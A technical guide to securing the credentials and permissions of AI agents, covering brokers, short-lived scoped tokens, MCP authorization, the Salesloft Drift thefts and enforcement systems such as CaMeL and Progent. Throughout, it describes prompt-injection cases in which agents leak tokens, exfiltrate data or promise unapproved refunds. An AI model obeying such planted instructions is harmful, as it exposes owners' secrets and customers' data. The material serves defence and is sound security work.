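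Base64 gives no protection. It represents any data using letters, digits and a few symbols, so that the data can be stored or sent as text. The word "password" becomes "cGFzc3dvcmQ=", and anyone can decode it without a key. People sometimes mistake the result for encryption because it looks scrambled. The s1ngularity attackers encoded their stolen data in Base64 twice, and GitGuardian decoded it with one short command. *GitInject* (2026), a study of agents in build workflows, found a live GitHub token in Base64 in a Git configuration file that an agent could open. In a test, the agent published the token in a comment. The recommended fix is a setting that stops the workflow from writing the token to the file.

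### Hasn't this always been good enough?

Developers have kept SSH keys and cloud passwords in protected files for decades. Making a file readable only by its owner keeps out other users of the machine, but the operating system checks which account is requesting the file, not which program or why. This was tolerable while the programs under a developer's account mostly did what they were written to do. As Ganesan notes, an agent may instead follow instructions in the text it reads.

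The old practice wasn't very safe either, since the s1ngularity script didn't need an agent to open its victims' files. But the objection is partly right. Whether the agent's account can read a secret matters more than how well the owner hides it, so a protected file works well when the agent runs under a different account from the file's owner. The operating system will then refuse to open the file for the agent.

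The table compares the usual credential stores when the agent and its tools share one account, the broker runs outside that account, and the attacker isn't an administrator of the machine.

| Store | Does it stop another user? | Does it stop malware running as the same user? | Does it stop the manipulated agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File readable only by its owner | Yes | No | No |
| Environment variable | Yes, on a standard Linux system | No | No |
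| System keychain | Yes | Sometimes. Some systems ask before an unfamiliar program reads an entry, while others let any of the user's programs read an unlocked keychain | No, if the agent can run a program that has access |
| Encrypted vault | Yes | No, if the login for the vault is on the machine | No, if the agent can fetch the secret |
| Credential broker | Yes, if it checks who is calling | It stops copying, but the malware may be able to send requests through the broker | It stops copying, but not misuse of the connection |
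| Hardware-held key | Yes | It stops copying, but the malware may be able to ask the chip for a signature | It stops copying, but not misuse of whatever the key opens |

A hardware-held key stays inside a chip, which uses it to sign requests. Ganesan proposes a scale that services could use to decide how far to trust an agent's key. Keys in ordinary software are at the bottom, followed by keys in a system keystore and then keys in dedicated hardware. The top level also isolates the agent's code from the rest of the machine. In Ganesan's design, a separate program asks the chip for signatures and refuses requests from any process it didn't start, though some operating systems can't reliably tell which processes those are. Nobody has fully built this design yet, and many services accept only API keys, which such hardware can't replace, so a broker is more practical for most owners today.

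### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a separate service that holds the secret and makes the authenticated call, so that the agent never sees the secret. When the assistant answers a customer, it works like this:

1. The assistant asks the broker to send a message and refers to the mailbox token by a label, such as "mailbox".
2. The broker checks which program is calling and whether its policy allows this request.
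3. The broker adds the real token and sends the request to the mail service.
4. The broker removes any credentials from the response and passes the rest to the assistant.

Anthropic recommends a simple version for high-security deployments of Claude Code, in which a proxy outside the agent's environment adds the key to requests. Maiti's design puts such a proxy next to each agent and sends even the calls to the model provider through it. The proxy limits the number, size and destinations of requests.

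The limit on destinations is essential. If the assistant could name any address, a hostile email might get it to request a page from the attacker's server, and the broker would attach the mailbox token to the request.

Jin and colleagues go further, because they think a general-purpose proxy still leaves the agent with too much power. Their prototype, CapSeal, first issues the agent a capability, much like the ones Hardy preferred. It's valid for one session and for a limited time and number of calls. For web requests, the capability fixes the server, the path and the type of request, and it can also restrict what the request contains. Each call includes a rising sequence number, a random value that works only once, and a timestamp, so a copy of an old call fails. For SSH, the broker runs an approved command itself instead of letting the agent ask for signatures, because an agent that could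 get any signature would be nearly as dangerous as one with the key.

Jin and colleagues tested this with fixed prompts that tried to extract an API key. The two comparison systems, which gave the agent the key directly, disclosed it in every trial, while CapSeal disclosed it in none. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to respond.

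The result is convincing evidence about copying, which the design should prevent anyway because the agent never has the key, but it provides little evidence about misuse. Jin and colleagues also tried to get each system to use its credentials for forbidden requests. None did, including the two without a broker, so the test can't show that a broker helps. None of the systems disclosed a key in the SSH trials either.

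### Removing the secrets

For the company's assistant, the work has six steps. If a credential has already appeared in public, its owner should revoke it immediately, before starting these steps.

1. **Make an inventory.** The owner lists each credential, what it opens, which program uses it and who can revoke it. The places in the first table are a good checklist. The inventory should identify credentials by name, so that it doesn't become another file full of secrets.
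2. **Scan for copies.** A secret scanner looks for strings with the typical form of a key or password. It should cover the whole Git history as well as current files, and also container images, logs, transcripts, the assistant's memory and old backups. Scanners recognise keys from well-known services more reliably than ordinary passwords, so the owner should also read through the main configuration files. It's better not to give this job to the assistant, because the results would end up in its transcript.
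3. **Revoke and replace.** Deleting a leaked key from a file doesn't stop anyone who has a copy, as the Nx victims found out. The owner has to cancel it at the service that issued it. This often breaks something that nobody remembered, which GitGuardian thinks is why so many companies leave old keys alone. The replacement should have narrower permissions and a shorter life where the service allows it.
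4. **Move the replacements to a broker.** New keys should go straight into the broker and never into the old file. If the broker isn't ready, the assistant can do without that access for a few days. The broker needs its own account on the server, or better, its own machine. The owner also has to restart the assistant and its tools, because a running program keeps the environment variables it started with.
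5. **Scan again.** The second scan often finds copies that a script or an update has restored. It should include the environment of each running program.
6. **Confirm that the assistant can't disclose the secret.** Asking the assistant for its password is a poor test, because a refusal shows only that the model declined this time.

A better test for the last step uses a made-up token. The owner replaces the real token in the broker with the made-up one and points the broker at a test server that repeats back whatever it receives, as some services do in their error messages. The owner gives the assistant ordinary work and a few requests to reveal its credentials, then searches everything the assistant's account can read, including transcripts and memory, for the made-up token. If it appears anywhere, the real token would have been exposed in the same way.

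Two more requests are worth trying from the assistant's account. One goes directly to the mail service without the broker and should fail with a 401. The other goes through the broker to an address that isn't on its list, and the broker should refuse it.

A small company can start without a product like CapSeal by running the mail tool as an MCP server under a separate account, with the token in a file that only this account can read. The tool then works as a simple broker. The assistant can ask it to read or send mail but can't open the file. The tool should offer only the actions the assistant needs, and shouldn't let the assistant choose which server receives the token.

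### What a broker leaves open

A broker controls only the requests that go through it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a similar gateway, points out that an agent's built-in shell or web tools may bypass it. The paper suggests using a program to check the configuration for such tools and making the gateway the network's only way out. Its strongest measure is keeping all secrets on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it has no credentials to use. Such a tool can still send out other data unless the owner also restricts the network.

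The broker is also an attractive target because it holds all the credentials in one place. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery, a service that hosts MCP servers for other people, that exposed a token with excessive permissions. That one token gave control of more than 3,000 servers and access to thousands of customers' keys. An administrator of the broker's machine can also read its secrets, and Jin and colleagues explicitly exclude this attacker from their threat model. Ganesan adds that a broker's secrets are usually still bearer tokens, so they work from anywhere if leaked.

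Some services issue new credentials to anyone with enough permissions. If the broker forwards every request to the cloud provider, a manipulated assistant could request a new administrator's key and receive it in the response. The broker may not recognise the key as a secret, because the key is new. Its policy should therefore block requests that create keys, users or login tokens.

The most important gap is that a broker doesn't prevent misuse of the connection. Maiti acknowledges that an attacker who takes over an agent can still use the proxy, so a broker doesn't solve the confused deputy problem. If the broker accepts any request to the cloud account, the assistant can still delete the database without seeing the key. To prevent that, the owner has to give the broker a key that can't delete databases or a rule that blocks the request.

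## Giving the agent narrow, short-lived permissions

The safest credential to put in the broker permits little beyond the current task and expires soon afterwards, which limits the harm the assistant could do by misusing it. Services can't easily issue such a credential while the assistant acts under its owner's name, because they can't tell the assistant from its owner. The assistant therefore needs its own identity.

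### An identity separate from the owner's

The assistant's changes currently appear at the code host under the owner's name, so the log can't show whether the owner, the assistant or a thief made a suspicious change.

OpenAI advises companies to treat an agent as a non-human account holder, closely linked to the people it works for but never the same as them. It lists four things that a request for access should tell the service. For a bug fix, the answers might look like this:

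| What the service should learn | Answer for the bug fix |
| --- | --- |
| Who or what is acting | The assistant, running on the company's rented server |
| On whose behalf | The owner |
| For what purpose and within what limits | Fixing one bug, by proposing a change in the repository "shop", before 10:15 |
| How another system can verify and audit this | A signature from the company's identity provider, and a task number that appears in the logs |

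A token copied from the owner's account shows only whose account it is.

A separate identity doesn't by itself limit what the assistant can do. If the assistant had its own account with administrator rights, its actions would be easier to trace but just as dangerous. The limits come from how the assistant gets its tokens.

### One task, from login to code host

Suppose the company has an identity provider, and the owner asks the assistant to fix a bug in "shop". A full version of the procedure OpenAI recommends would have six steps.

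1. **The owner signs in.** The identity provider checks the owner's passkey or password and issues a signed statement of who has logged in. The usual format is OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth.
2. **The runtime proves its identity.** The runtime is the running copy of the agent framework. If it used a password from a file, the company would have another plaintext credential to protect. With workload identity, the platform that runs the program vouches for it instead. SPIFFE is a common standard for this. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks facts about the program, such as which machine and account it runs on, and gives it a short-lived certificate that it renews automatically.
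3. **The identity provider issues a task token.** This token records the owner, the runtime and the permitted purpose. The code host wouldn't accept it. The framework can only trade it for narrower tokens.
4. **The framework exchanges the task token.** OAuth token exchange, a standard from 2020, lets a program swap one token for another. As Ganesan explains, the request can carry both a subject, on whose behalf the program acts (the owner), and an actor, which is doing the work (the assistant). It also names an audience, meaning the service that should accept the new token, and a scope. Here the result is a token that works only at the code host, only for reading "shop" and proposing changes to it, and only for 15 minutes.
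5. **The framework sends its request with proof that it holds a key.** DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", ties the token to a private key that the framework keeps. Each request carries a new signature made with that key, so a copy of the token is useless without it.
6. **The code host checks the request.** It verifies who issued the token, whether it has expired, whether the code host is the intended audience, and whether the signature matches the key. Then it checks that the scope covers this action on this repository.

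Many code hosts accept only tokens from their own authorization server. For these hosts, the identity provider can issue a statement that the host's server exchanges for the final token. A draft standard, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), describes this exchange, and Ganesan reports that identity providers for large companies have already adopted the standard for agents.

If the assistant now reads a hostile issue like the one in Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, it may try to open the other private repositories, but the code host will deny it access.

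This depends on who chooses the scope in step 4. If the framework lets the model write the request and the identity provider approves every request, an attacker can write an issue that tells the model to request more access. The identity provider therefore has to compare the request with the task. When a legitimate task needs more access, OpenAI recommends that the agent pause until someone decides whether to grant it, because silently widening the token would defeat the purpose of keeping permissions narrow.

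### What MCP requires and what it leaves open

The Model Context Protocol covers part of this procedure. Its current rules date from 28 July 2026 and are in the main authorization specification and a companion document, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). For developers who choose to support authorization over the web, they come out like this:

| Measure | Status |
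| --- | --- |
| The client names the server it wants to use when it requests a token | Required |
| The server rejects tokens issued for other servers | Required |
| The client sends the token with every request, and never in the web address | Required |
| The client proves that it started the login before it can redeem the temporary code (a method called PKCE) | Required |
| The authorization server replaces refresh tokens regularly for clients that can't keep a secret, such as desktop programs | Required |
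| Access tokens are short-lived | Recommended |
| The client requests only the scopes it needs | Recommended |
| The company's identity provider decides which servers employees may use | Optional extension |

The rules strictly limit where a token works but not how long it lasts, so an MCP server can conform even if its tokens last a year. The core specification also uses bearer tokens, so a copied token still works at the server it was meant for.

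Under the Model Context Protocol, when a server refuses a request because the token's scope is too narrow, the client should normally request a new token that covers the old scopes plus the new one. This spares the user repeated approvals, but an agent that works through twenty different tasks in a day may end up with a token that carries the permissions for all twenty. The specification allows clients to handle the refusal in other ways, and it's better for an agent to get a separate token for each task and discard it afterwards.

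With the Model Context Protocol extension for companies, employees don't have to approve each server by hand, and administrators can see and control which servers employees use. It's a sensible choice for a firm that already has an identity provider, though it determines only which servers an agent can reach, not what the agent should do there.

Many servers lack the sound authentication that these distinctions depend on. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, over 40 percent of which exposed their tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

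### What a short lifetime buys

Suppose the company replaces a key every 90 days and a thief copies it at a random moment in between. The copy works for 45 days on average. A copy of a 15-minute token works for 7.5 minutes on average, which reduces the thief's average time by a factor of 8,640.

The gain could be even larger in practice, because companies often forget to replace their keys. But shortening the time a stolen credential works doesn't reduce the damage proportionally. In one of the thefts described below, the thief needed 3 minutes and 22 seconds to export the text of a company's support cases. A 15-minute token copied at a random moment in its lifetime would stay valid long enough for that export about 78 percent of the time.

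The gain also shrinks when the thief can get new tokens. Suppose the thief controls the machine that renews the token until the owner cleans it, but the owner forgets to revoke the credentials. The thief has access for the time on the machine, T, plus whatever life remains in the last token copied. The short token reduces the thief's access time by a factor of (T + 45 days) / (T + 7.5 minutes).

| Thief's time on the machine | Total access with the 90-day key | Total access with the 15-minute token | Ratio |
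| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just long enough to copy the credential | 45 days | 7.5 minutes | 8,640 |
| 1 hour | 45 days and 1 hour | 1 hour and 7.5 minutes | 961 |
| 1 day | 46 days | 1 day and 7.5 minutes | 46 |
| 10 days | 55 days | 10 days and 7.5 minutes | 5.5 |
| 90 days | 135 days | 90 days and 7.5 minutes | 1.5 |

If the owner revokes every credential while cleaning the machine, both kinds stop working at about the same time, so the ratio is close to 1 for any long stay.

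A stolen refresh token has a similar effect. Someone who manipulates the assistant through an email doesn't need to copy a token, because the assistant always has a fresh one. Short lifetimes mainly protect against copies that end up in logs, transcripts and backups, where people often find them days or months later. Credentials leak this way often enough to make short lifetimes worthwhile.

DPoP protects against copied tokens more directly, because a copy is useless from the start without the key. But it has the same weakness against a thief on the machine, who may be able to use the key there.

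### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers used the tokens of Drift, an AI chat product, to steal data from companies that had connected it to their customer records. Drift belongs to the sales software company Salesloft and chats with visitors on its customers' websites. Many customers had linked it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records.

Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which carries the company's notices and a summary of the security firm Mandiant's investigation, dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March 2025. Between March and June the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code from several repositories and added a guest user. The attacker also used GitHub personal access tokens to look for secrets, and stole some from environment variables. Later the attacker got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for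 its customers' connections. CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft hadn't said how the attacker got into either GitHub or the cloud environment, and the final summary doesn't settle this.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from 8 to 18 August the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords, Amazon keys and other credentials. Google, where the researchers work, told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The attacker also used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

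Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, was one of the victims and published a detailed account (Cloudflare, 2025). The attacker used Drift's credential to log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent parts of the next few days working out how its support system was organised. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare didn't hear about the theft until 23 August. It found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

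None of these accounts suggests that anyone had to trick Drift's model. The attacker had valid tokens, and Salesforce accepted them from machines unrelated to Drift, including some on the anonymity network Tor.

Shorter-lived access tokens alone probably wouldn't have prevented this. The attacker had also stolen refresh tokens, according to The Hacker News, and had been inside Drift's systems. Narrower permissions would have helped more. Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch, and it's hard to see why that should require permission to export old support cases. Cloudflare later advised giving outside applications as little access as possible and replacing their secrets regularly, and it now replaces its own every week.

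Another customer, the identity company Okta, reports in *The Salesloft incident* that someone tried to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted that token only from certain IP addresses. This restriction is similar to DPoP but cruder, since it ties the token to a network location instead of a key. It is consistent with the zero trust principle that location earns no trust, because Okta required a valid token as well as the right location.

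Many companies don't do this because, as CyberScoop reports, setting up such restrictions is often laborious manual work and requires help from every vendor involved. The restrictions are still needed, though. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes how, from late October 2025, attackers stole and reused tokens from Gainsight, another application that companies connect to Salesforce. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and again reports no damage.

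### Four frameworks with a hijacked model

Drift's customers depended on limits that Salesforce enforced. A developer who builds an agent might hope that the agent framework would supply some limits too. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, checked whether four common ones do. They assume that an attacker completely controls the model's output and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority somebody gave it. They consider four threats:

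- A confused deputy, here an agent misled by text it reads.
- Token theft, where an attacker copies a token and uses it somewhere else.
- Privilege escalation, where the agent obtains or uses permissions that its task doesn't need.
- A compromised sub-agent that holds more authority than its part of the task requires.

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are frameworks for building agents and teams of agents. The fourth entry is the MCP authorization specification.

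| Framework | Method | Confused deputy | Token theft | Privilege escalation | Compromised sub-agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran a scripted agent | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
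| MCP, July 2026 | Read the specification | Not prevented | Partly prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |

Only the LangGraph row comes from an experiment. Dantuluri and Sundi built a real LangGraph workflow, replaced the model with a script that made forbidden tool calls, and checked whether the tools ran. Replacing the model makes sense because the experiment tests what happens after the model has failed. The other three rows are based on reading alone. This is still fairly convincing for CrewAI and AutoGen, since a missing permission check is easier to spot in code than a subtle flaw in an existing one. Mellafe Zuvic reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph and two other toolkits in a separate audit, which Dantuluri and Sundi cite.

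"Not prevented" describes the default settings. A developer can add the missing checks, and Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system. The result shows that LangGraph won't protect a developer who assumes it handles permissions, not that every agent built with it is open to attack.

The paper's MCP results are less reliable, partly because two of its tables conflict. In one, MCP gets partial credit for replacing keys and revoking access but none for audit records. In the other, it gets partial credit for audit records and none for the other two. The paper also gives MCP full credit for short-lived tokens, which the specification only recommends.

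MCP does seem to have a gap in how agents pass permissions to other agents. Suppose the assistant starts a sub-agent to run the tests for its bug fix. The sub-agent needs to read "shop" but not to propose changes, so it should get a narrower token than the assistant's, and anything it starts should get the same permissions or fewer. Security researchers call this attenuation. Dantuluri and Sundi find no rule for it in MCP, and no existing standard that combines attenuation with key-bound, short-lived tokens and a check outside the model.

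They built a small broker, about 160 lines of Python, that does combine them. It blocked all four threats in their tests and resisted 11 attacks on its design. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 when every agent shared one token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so the broker adds little delay.

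These numbers mostly show that the code works as designed. The sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions because that was the average size of its tasks. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, but random forgeries have practically no chance against a sound signature. The more useful finding is that the sub-agent's reach stays the same as the company adds systems, whereas with a shared token it grows with each new system.

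Dantuluri and Sundi report that a stolen token still worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity, which is the same weakness as in the table of token lifetimes. The broker's protection against confused deputies is also limited, because it stops only actions outside an agent's grant. A manipulated assistant could still propose a harmful change in "shop". Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code, so nobody else can repeat the tests.

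### The Agent Authenticator

In the procedure above, the company still needs a way to protect the framework's private key and to prove that a person agreed to the limits. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design from November 2026, addresses both. It borrows from passkeys, which let people log in without a password. Each website gets its own passkey. The private part stays on the user's device, and the browser identifies the site the user is on, so a fake site can't get a signature that works on the real one. But a passkey requires a human gesture, such as a fingerprint, for every login, so an agent working at night can't use one.

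In Ganesan's design, the authenticator is a program that runs separately from the agent and keeps a different key for each agent and service in secure hardware. The framework gives the authenticator the identity of the service at the other end of the connection, and the model cannot influence this. If a hostile email directs the assistant to a fake code host, the authenticator has no key for that address.

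The owner sets the limits in a mandate, a statement that the owner signs with an ordinary passkey. It lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, whether the agent may delegate, and when the mandate expires. With a mandate in place, the bug fix would go like this:

1. The code host sends a random challenge that is good for one use.
2. The authenticator checks that the mandate permits the action. If the action needs approval, it sends a summary to the owner's phone, and the owner approves that single action with a passkey.
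3. The authenticator signs a statement that contains the challenge, the code host's address, the action and a counter that rises each time.
4. The code host checks the signature, the mandate and any approval. If the counter hasn't risen, someone may have cloned the key, so the code host revokes it.
5. The code host issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

An agent can pass on part of its authority only if its mandate allows this, and the new mandate can't permit more than the old one.

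Ganesan expects the design would have blocked three of the five incidents in the paper, including the Nx theft, and contained the other two. Drift isn't one of the five, but key-bound tokens would probably have stopped the attacker from using copied tokens over Tor. An attacker who stayed inside Drift's cloud might still have found a way to request signatures there.

These judgments are about a design that nobody has fully built. There are no measurements of its speed or of how people cope with it, and Ganesan's security analysis is informal. Owners might approve requests on their phones without reading them, which Ganesan admits needs study. Services would also have to accept the new signatures. The design is meant to make that easier by working through OAuth, MCP, Git and SSH, with a credential broker as a fallback for services that support none of them.

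### Standards in progress

The US standards institute NIST is considering the same problems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper from February, proposes a project that would apply existing standards, such as OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and MCP, to agents. NIST would build a working example from commercial products and base a practice guide on it.

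The paper leaves most of its questions open, including how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. This is the hardest part of choosing a scope, and no token format solves it. The project would start with agents inside organisations and leave out unknown agents from outside, such as one a customer sends to negotiate a refund.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses. In a conference session on 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) still described the project as planned, so companies have no NIST guide to follow yet.

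The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is a little further along. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe how to use OAuth and workload identity for agents without proposing a new protocol. They work for companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and Okta. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and continues it under a new name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may change a lot before it becomes a standard, if it ever does. Ganesan objects that the successor draft doesn't tie an agent's key to a device or to the passkey of the person who approved the agent. Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, has a competing draft that gives each agent its own signing key.

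A company doesn't have to wait for the drafts, because token exchange became a standard in 2020 and DPoP in 2023. The drafts may eventually add agreement on how to combine them, so that a token from one company's identity provider has the same meaning at another company's service.

### What the small company can do now

The company with the assistant probably has no identity provider and doesn't need one for a single agent. It can get much of the benefit from settings that its services already offer:

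1. **Give the assistant its own account at each service.** At the code host, this account can read the repositories it works on and propose changes, but not merge them or change the settings.
2. **Use temporary credentials where they exist.** The large cloud providers can issue credentials that expire within an hour or less, for a role with a fixed list of permissions. The broker should request them, so that the assistant can't choose the role.
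3. **Restrict the remaining keys by address.** This was laborious for companies with dozens of vendors, but the assistant runs on one server with one address. If a service offers the setting, it takes a few minutes.
4. **Set an expiry date on keys that have to last.** A key that expires after 90 days will eventually break something, and the owner should note the date. That is still better than a forgotten key that works for years.

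The owner can then test each limit with a harmless request. An expired token or one meant for another service should produce a 401. If the assistant's account tries to merge a change with a valid token, it should get a 403. A request from the owner's laptop should also fail if it uses a key restricted to the server.

Mailbox access is harder to narrow because mail services usually offer broad permissions, such as reading or sending mail, and the assistant needs both. No standard scope limits the assistant to replying to a particular customer about a particular order, so even a 15-minute token lets it send any message in the mailbox to any address. Preventing that requires checking each message before it goes out.

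## Checking and containing each action outside the model

An agent can log in correctly, hold a narrow token and still do the wrong thing, as in OpenAI's example of an invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription. Suppose the agent has its own identity and a 15-minute token that permits only payments of up to $500 to approved vendors. The renewal costs $300 and the vendor is approved, so the payment goes through. But a renewal is a contract with legal consequences, and OpenAI argues that signing one falls outside the agent's task.

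The missing check compares the payment with the task. If the task is to pay approved invoices, each payment should refer to an approved invoice with the same vendor and amount. A renewal that nobody ordered has no such invoice, so its payment can wait for a person's decision while ordinary invoices go through without delay.

### How a policy enforcement point decides

A policy enforcement point makes this comparison before a tool runs. *Agentao* (2026), which describes an agent framework with such a component built in, treats the decision as a function of the tool, its arguments, the current state of the run and the policy. It works like this:

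1. The model proposes a call, such as sending a certain text to a certain address.
2. The framework passes the call to the enforcement point.
3. The enforcement point compares the call with the policy and with facts about the task, such as which customer wrote in.
4. It allows the call, blocks it, or holds it until a person decides.

The model takes no part in the comparison, so an email that fools the model doesn't change the policy. This holds only if the agent can't edit the policy, so a different account should own it. The credential broker is a convenient place for the check because the assistant's authenticated requests already pass through it.

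The policy should block any call that matches no rule. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. With this default, the new action stays unavailable until somebody reviews it.

Many owners put such rules in the agent's instructions instead. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. The paper says a prompt can help a model choose a sensible plan, but recommends a hard check for any rule concrete enough to have one, such as "send mail only to the customer who wrote in" but not "be tactful."

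### A policy for the assistant

The following policy covers the assistant's work on one customer's message. The framework treats each incoming message as a separate task.

```
The framework sets these values before the model reads the message:
    customer   = the sender's address
    thread     = earlier messages to and from that address
    repository = "shop"
```

For each proposed call:
    read_mail(message)
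        allow if message is in thread; otherwise block
    send_mail(to, text, files)
        allow if to = customer, and files is empty,
              and fewer than 50 messages have gone out today
        otherwise ask the owner
    propose_change(repo, change)
        allow if repo = repository; otherwise block
    run_tests(repo)
        allow if repo = repository, inside the container only
        otherwise block
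    any other call
        block

If a value is missing or a check can't run: block
```

The framework has to take the customer's address from the sender field and ignore any separate reply-to address. Otherwise a stranger could forge a customer's name on a message and have the answer, with details from that customer's earlier messages, sent to a different address.

Suppose a customer's message contains hidden instructions, and the assistant proposes three calls while handling it:

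| Proposed call | Comparison with the policy | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send the customer the delivery date | Right recipient, no files, under the daily limit | Allow |
| Send the source code of "shop" to an unknown address | Wrong recipient, and a file attached | Ask the owner |
| Tell the customer that the company has approved a $900 refund | Right recipient, no files, under the daily limit | Allow |

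The customer asked for the refund in the hidden text, and the assistant obeyed even though nobody had approved it. The policy treats the message the same as the one about the delivery date because the harm is in the text, which the policy doesn't check.

The owner could add a rule that holds any message containing the word "refund", but this would delay legitimate messages and miss one that promises "your money back". A second model could flag promises, but it can make mistakes and so can't serve as a firm limit. A better fix is to give the assistant a separate refund tool with a field for the amount. The policy can then compare the amount with the price of the order and require the owner's approval for refunds above, say, $50. *ConfGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that maintain machinery, by checking whether the values in a call are physically consistent with a model of the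 machine. A refund tool limits how much the company pays out automatically, but the assistant could still promise $900 in a letter.

### CaMeL and the origin of data

Researchers have built enforcement systems that generate much of their own policy. They have tested many of these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, team chat, travel and banking. In these tests, attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads.

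CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, keeps a record of where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to look up Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of a meeting:

1. One model sees only the request and writes a short program, which fetches the last email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
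2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. The interpreter that runs the program records that the address came from an email.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks whether the address is one the user already trusts. If it isn't, the user has to approve the message.

A hostile email can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never sees the email. The email can still supply a false address, so the check in the last step is necessary. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents Microsoft's Fides, which similarly labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness and uses the labels to enforce policy.

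The restrictions make some tasks harder or impossible. ConfGuard reports that CaMeL succeeds on 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks. CaMeL also works better for requests whose steps are clear in advance than for an order like "do what the customer asks".

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three agents, each with its own CaMeL. A coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent, summarised them, and pasted the summary into its instructions to an agent that sends notifications. The summary included text that an attacker had planted in the database. Because the notification agent treated everything in its instructions as an order from its user, it followed the planted text and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The paper's extension of CaMeL, multi-CaMeL,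 sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The drop from 0.2 percent to zero is too small to matter by itself, but the demonstration shows that an attacker who looks for the gap between agents can find it. Multi-CaMeL reduces the number of tasks completed, though only slightly with the strongest models.

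### Progent and Sapien

Progent checks each tool call against a policy, which is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, the first policy permits only finding that email. When the agent finds that the to-do list includes posting a summary to Slack, the model proposes permitting that too.

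This could let a hostile email widen the policy. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, to check whether a proposed policy permits anything the old one didn't. Changes that only narrow the policy take effect at once, and those that widen it need approval. On AgentDojo, only 6 percent of changes needed approval.

Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on the ASB benchmark, while agents completed about as many tasks as before. However, these tests automatically approved every widening of the policy, to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore show that these attacks rarely fooled the model writing the policy, but they barely test the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and every widening, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

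The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now old. With Claude Sonnet 4, also old but more resistant, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8 to 0.5 percent. Current models probably have an even lower rate without Progent, so it would prevent fewer attacks on this benchmark. Real attackers can also use attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address that last problem with a stricter test in *Sapien*, a Google system from October 2026. They assume that the attacker already controls the agent's model completely, and ask whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

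Sapien's policies can depend on what happened earlier in the task. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", a list of permitted tools would have to allow payments to anyone. Sapien can require the agent to read the list of transactions first, and then permit a payment only if it goes to a sender on that list and the amount is also on the list. A model writes the policy before the agent starts, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation.

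| System | Benchmark | Attacks that succeed without it | Attacks that succeed with it | Cost in completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-CaMeL | Multi-agent AgentDojo | 12.9% | 0.0% | Modest with the strongest models, larger with weaker ones |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little or none |
| Progent | ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | Little or none |
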